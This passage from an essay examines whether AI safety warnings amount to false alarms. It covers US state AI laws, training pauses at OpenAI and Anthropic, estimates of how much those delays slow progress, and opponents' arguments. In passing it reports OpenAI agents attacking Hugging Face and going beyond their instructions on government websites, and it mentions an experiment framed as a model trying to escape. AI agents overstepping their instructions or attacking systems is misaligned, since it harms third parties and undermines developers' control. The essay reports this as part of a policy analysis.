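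The search has limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them followed the writer because they had similar views. The writer also set the standard and judged the replies. Hansen and Tickner's count of environmental false alarms showed how much a strict definition can reduce the total, and the writer's definition excluded every warning without a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, has repeatedly refused to say when dangerous AI will arrive, so his predictions could not qualify. The writer thought the refusal might be admirable or a way of avoiding the test.

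A wider search would have found at least one failed prediction by a prominent figure. The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky, at about twenty, had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. It's fair to count that forecast when judging how much to rely on his instincts about doom, though he was very young and it concerned a different technology.

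One reader pointed out that a popular Twitter account had described a safety experiment on one of Anthropic's models as though the company had caught it trying to escape, and had left out that researchers had set up the situation. Another reader thought the post was a fair summary. The writer agreed that the account exaggerated but did not count the post as crying wolf, and wondered whether this definition was too pedantic. It may be, if the question is whether the public will believe the next warning, because people who often see exaggerated posts might lose trust in safety advocates even if no dated prediction ever fails.

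The writer did set a deadline of ten years, ending in 2035, for judging the movement as a whole. If AI able to take power from humanity has not appeared by then, the writer thinks it will be fair to say that safety advocates cried wolf.

### What governments and companies did

By December 2026 institutions had done quite a lot about AI, which suggests that a history of false alarms had not made them unwilling to act, though most of the new laws were mild and recent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for reporting critical incidents. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

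These are mainly what Casper and colleagues call process rules. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It requires developers to publish their precautions and follow them but lets them choose how strict those precautions are, so it could not be relied on to prevent such an attack.

Congress had passed no comparable law. In early December 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the lack of a federal law as part of a longer argument over whether Congress should override the states. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

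The companies went further than the law required. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused training again in September, after finding that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". After a missed warning, OpenAI seems to have lowered its threshold for acting, as the beta-shift cycle predicts. It is too early to tell whether any of these pauses were unnecessary.

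In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company said that no incident had prompted its decision. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better ones.

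### Six weeks, or two to three days

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The gain is small largely because Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

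The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. If it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, the AI Futures Project estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that the same wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be nearly as good. They used the project's forecasting model, so their result does not independently confirm its estimates. All these figures depend on the assumption that AI will soon speed up its own development, which many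 sceptics reject.

Someone who thinks that safe superintelligence will take many years, as Lifland does, will see two or three days as a serious underreaction. But Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve alignment and security, rather than to postpone dangerous capabilities, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If six weeks of work makes the model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it gains no time. Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay is between about a ninth and a quarter of a lead that size. The decision can therefore be a large sacrifice for the company even if everyone else gains little from it.

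### The reasons opponents give

Some opponents of stronger measures appeal to past alarms. Andreessen did so in 2023, as did several commentators after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. That month the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opened its article *Is AI doomsday another bust?* with the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012. But someone can believe that executives exaggerate AI's dangers and still support stronger measures. Jones argues at length that they exaggerate, yet wants regulation, partly because the exaggerations distract people from risks that Jones considers real.

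Officials and companies with the power to refuse a measure have mostly given other reasons. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than the one he signed a year later. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules.

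When reporters asked President Trump about AI in September 2026, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown. Amodei takes those fears seriously, but he also mentions rivals when he argues against a complete pause. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

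Other opponents question the motives of the people who give warnings. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that call the warnings a paid campaign to promote left-wing politics or protect the leading companies from competitors. Johnston criticizes these accounts and suspects that the industry is promoting them. Alexander responds to the claim about protecting companies by noting that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but not that they are right.

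In these examples, the people who cite past false alarms are mainly commentators and investors, while decision-makers tend to cite competition, cost or the design of a particular measure. The examples therefore give only weak support to the claim that a one-sided history has made institutions slow to act on AI. The claim could still be true, because people don't always state or know their real reasons. Trump's belief that the fears are overblown, for instance, could come from remembering earlier scares.

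One way to tell why someone opposes a slowdown is to ask what would change their mind. Someone who objects only because of China should accept a slowdown if China accepted one too, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would still oppose it. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause unworkable. They disagree about how China would respond and how long it will take to learn to build AI safely, and counting past false alarms would not resolve either disagreement.
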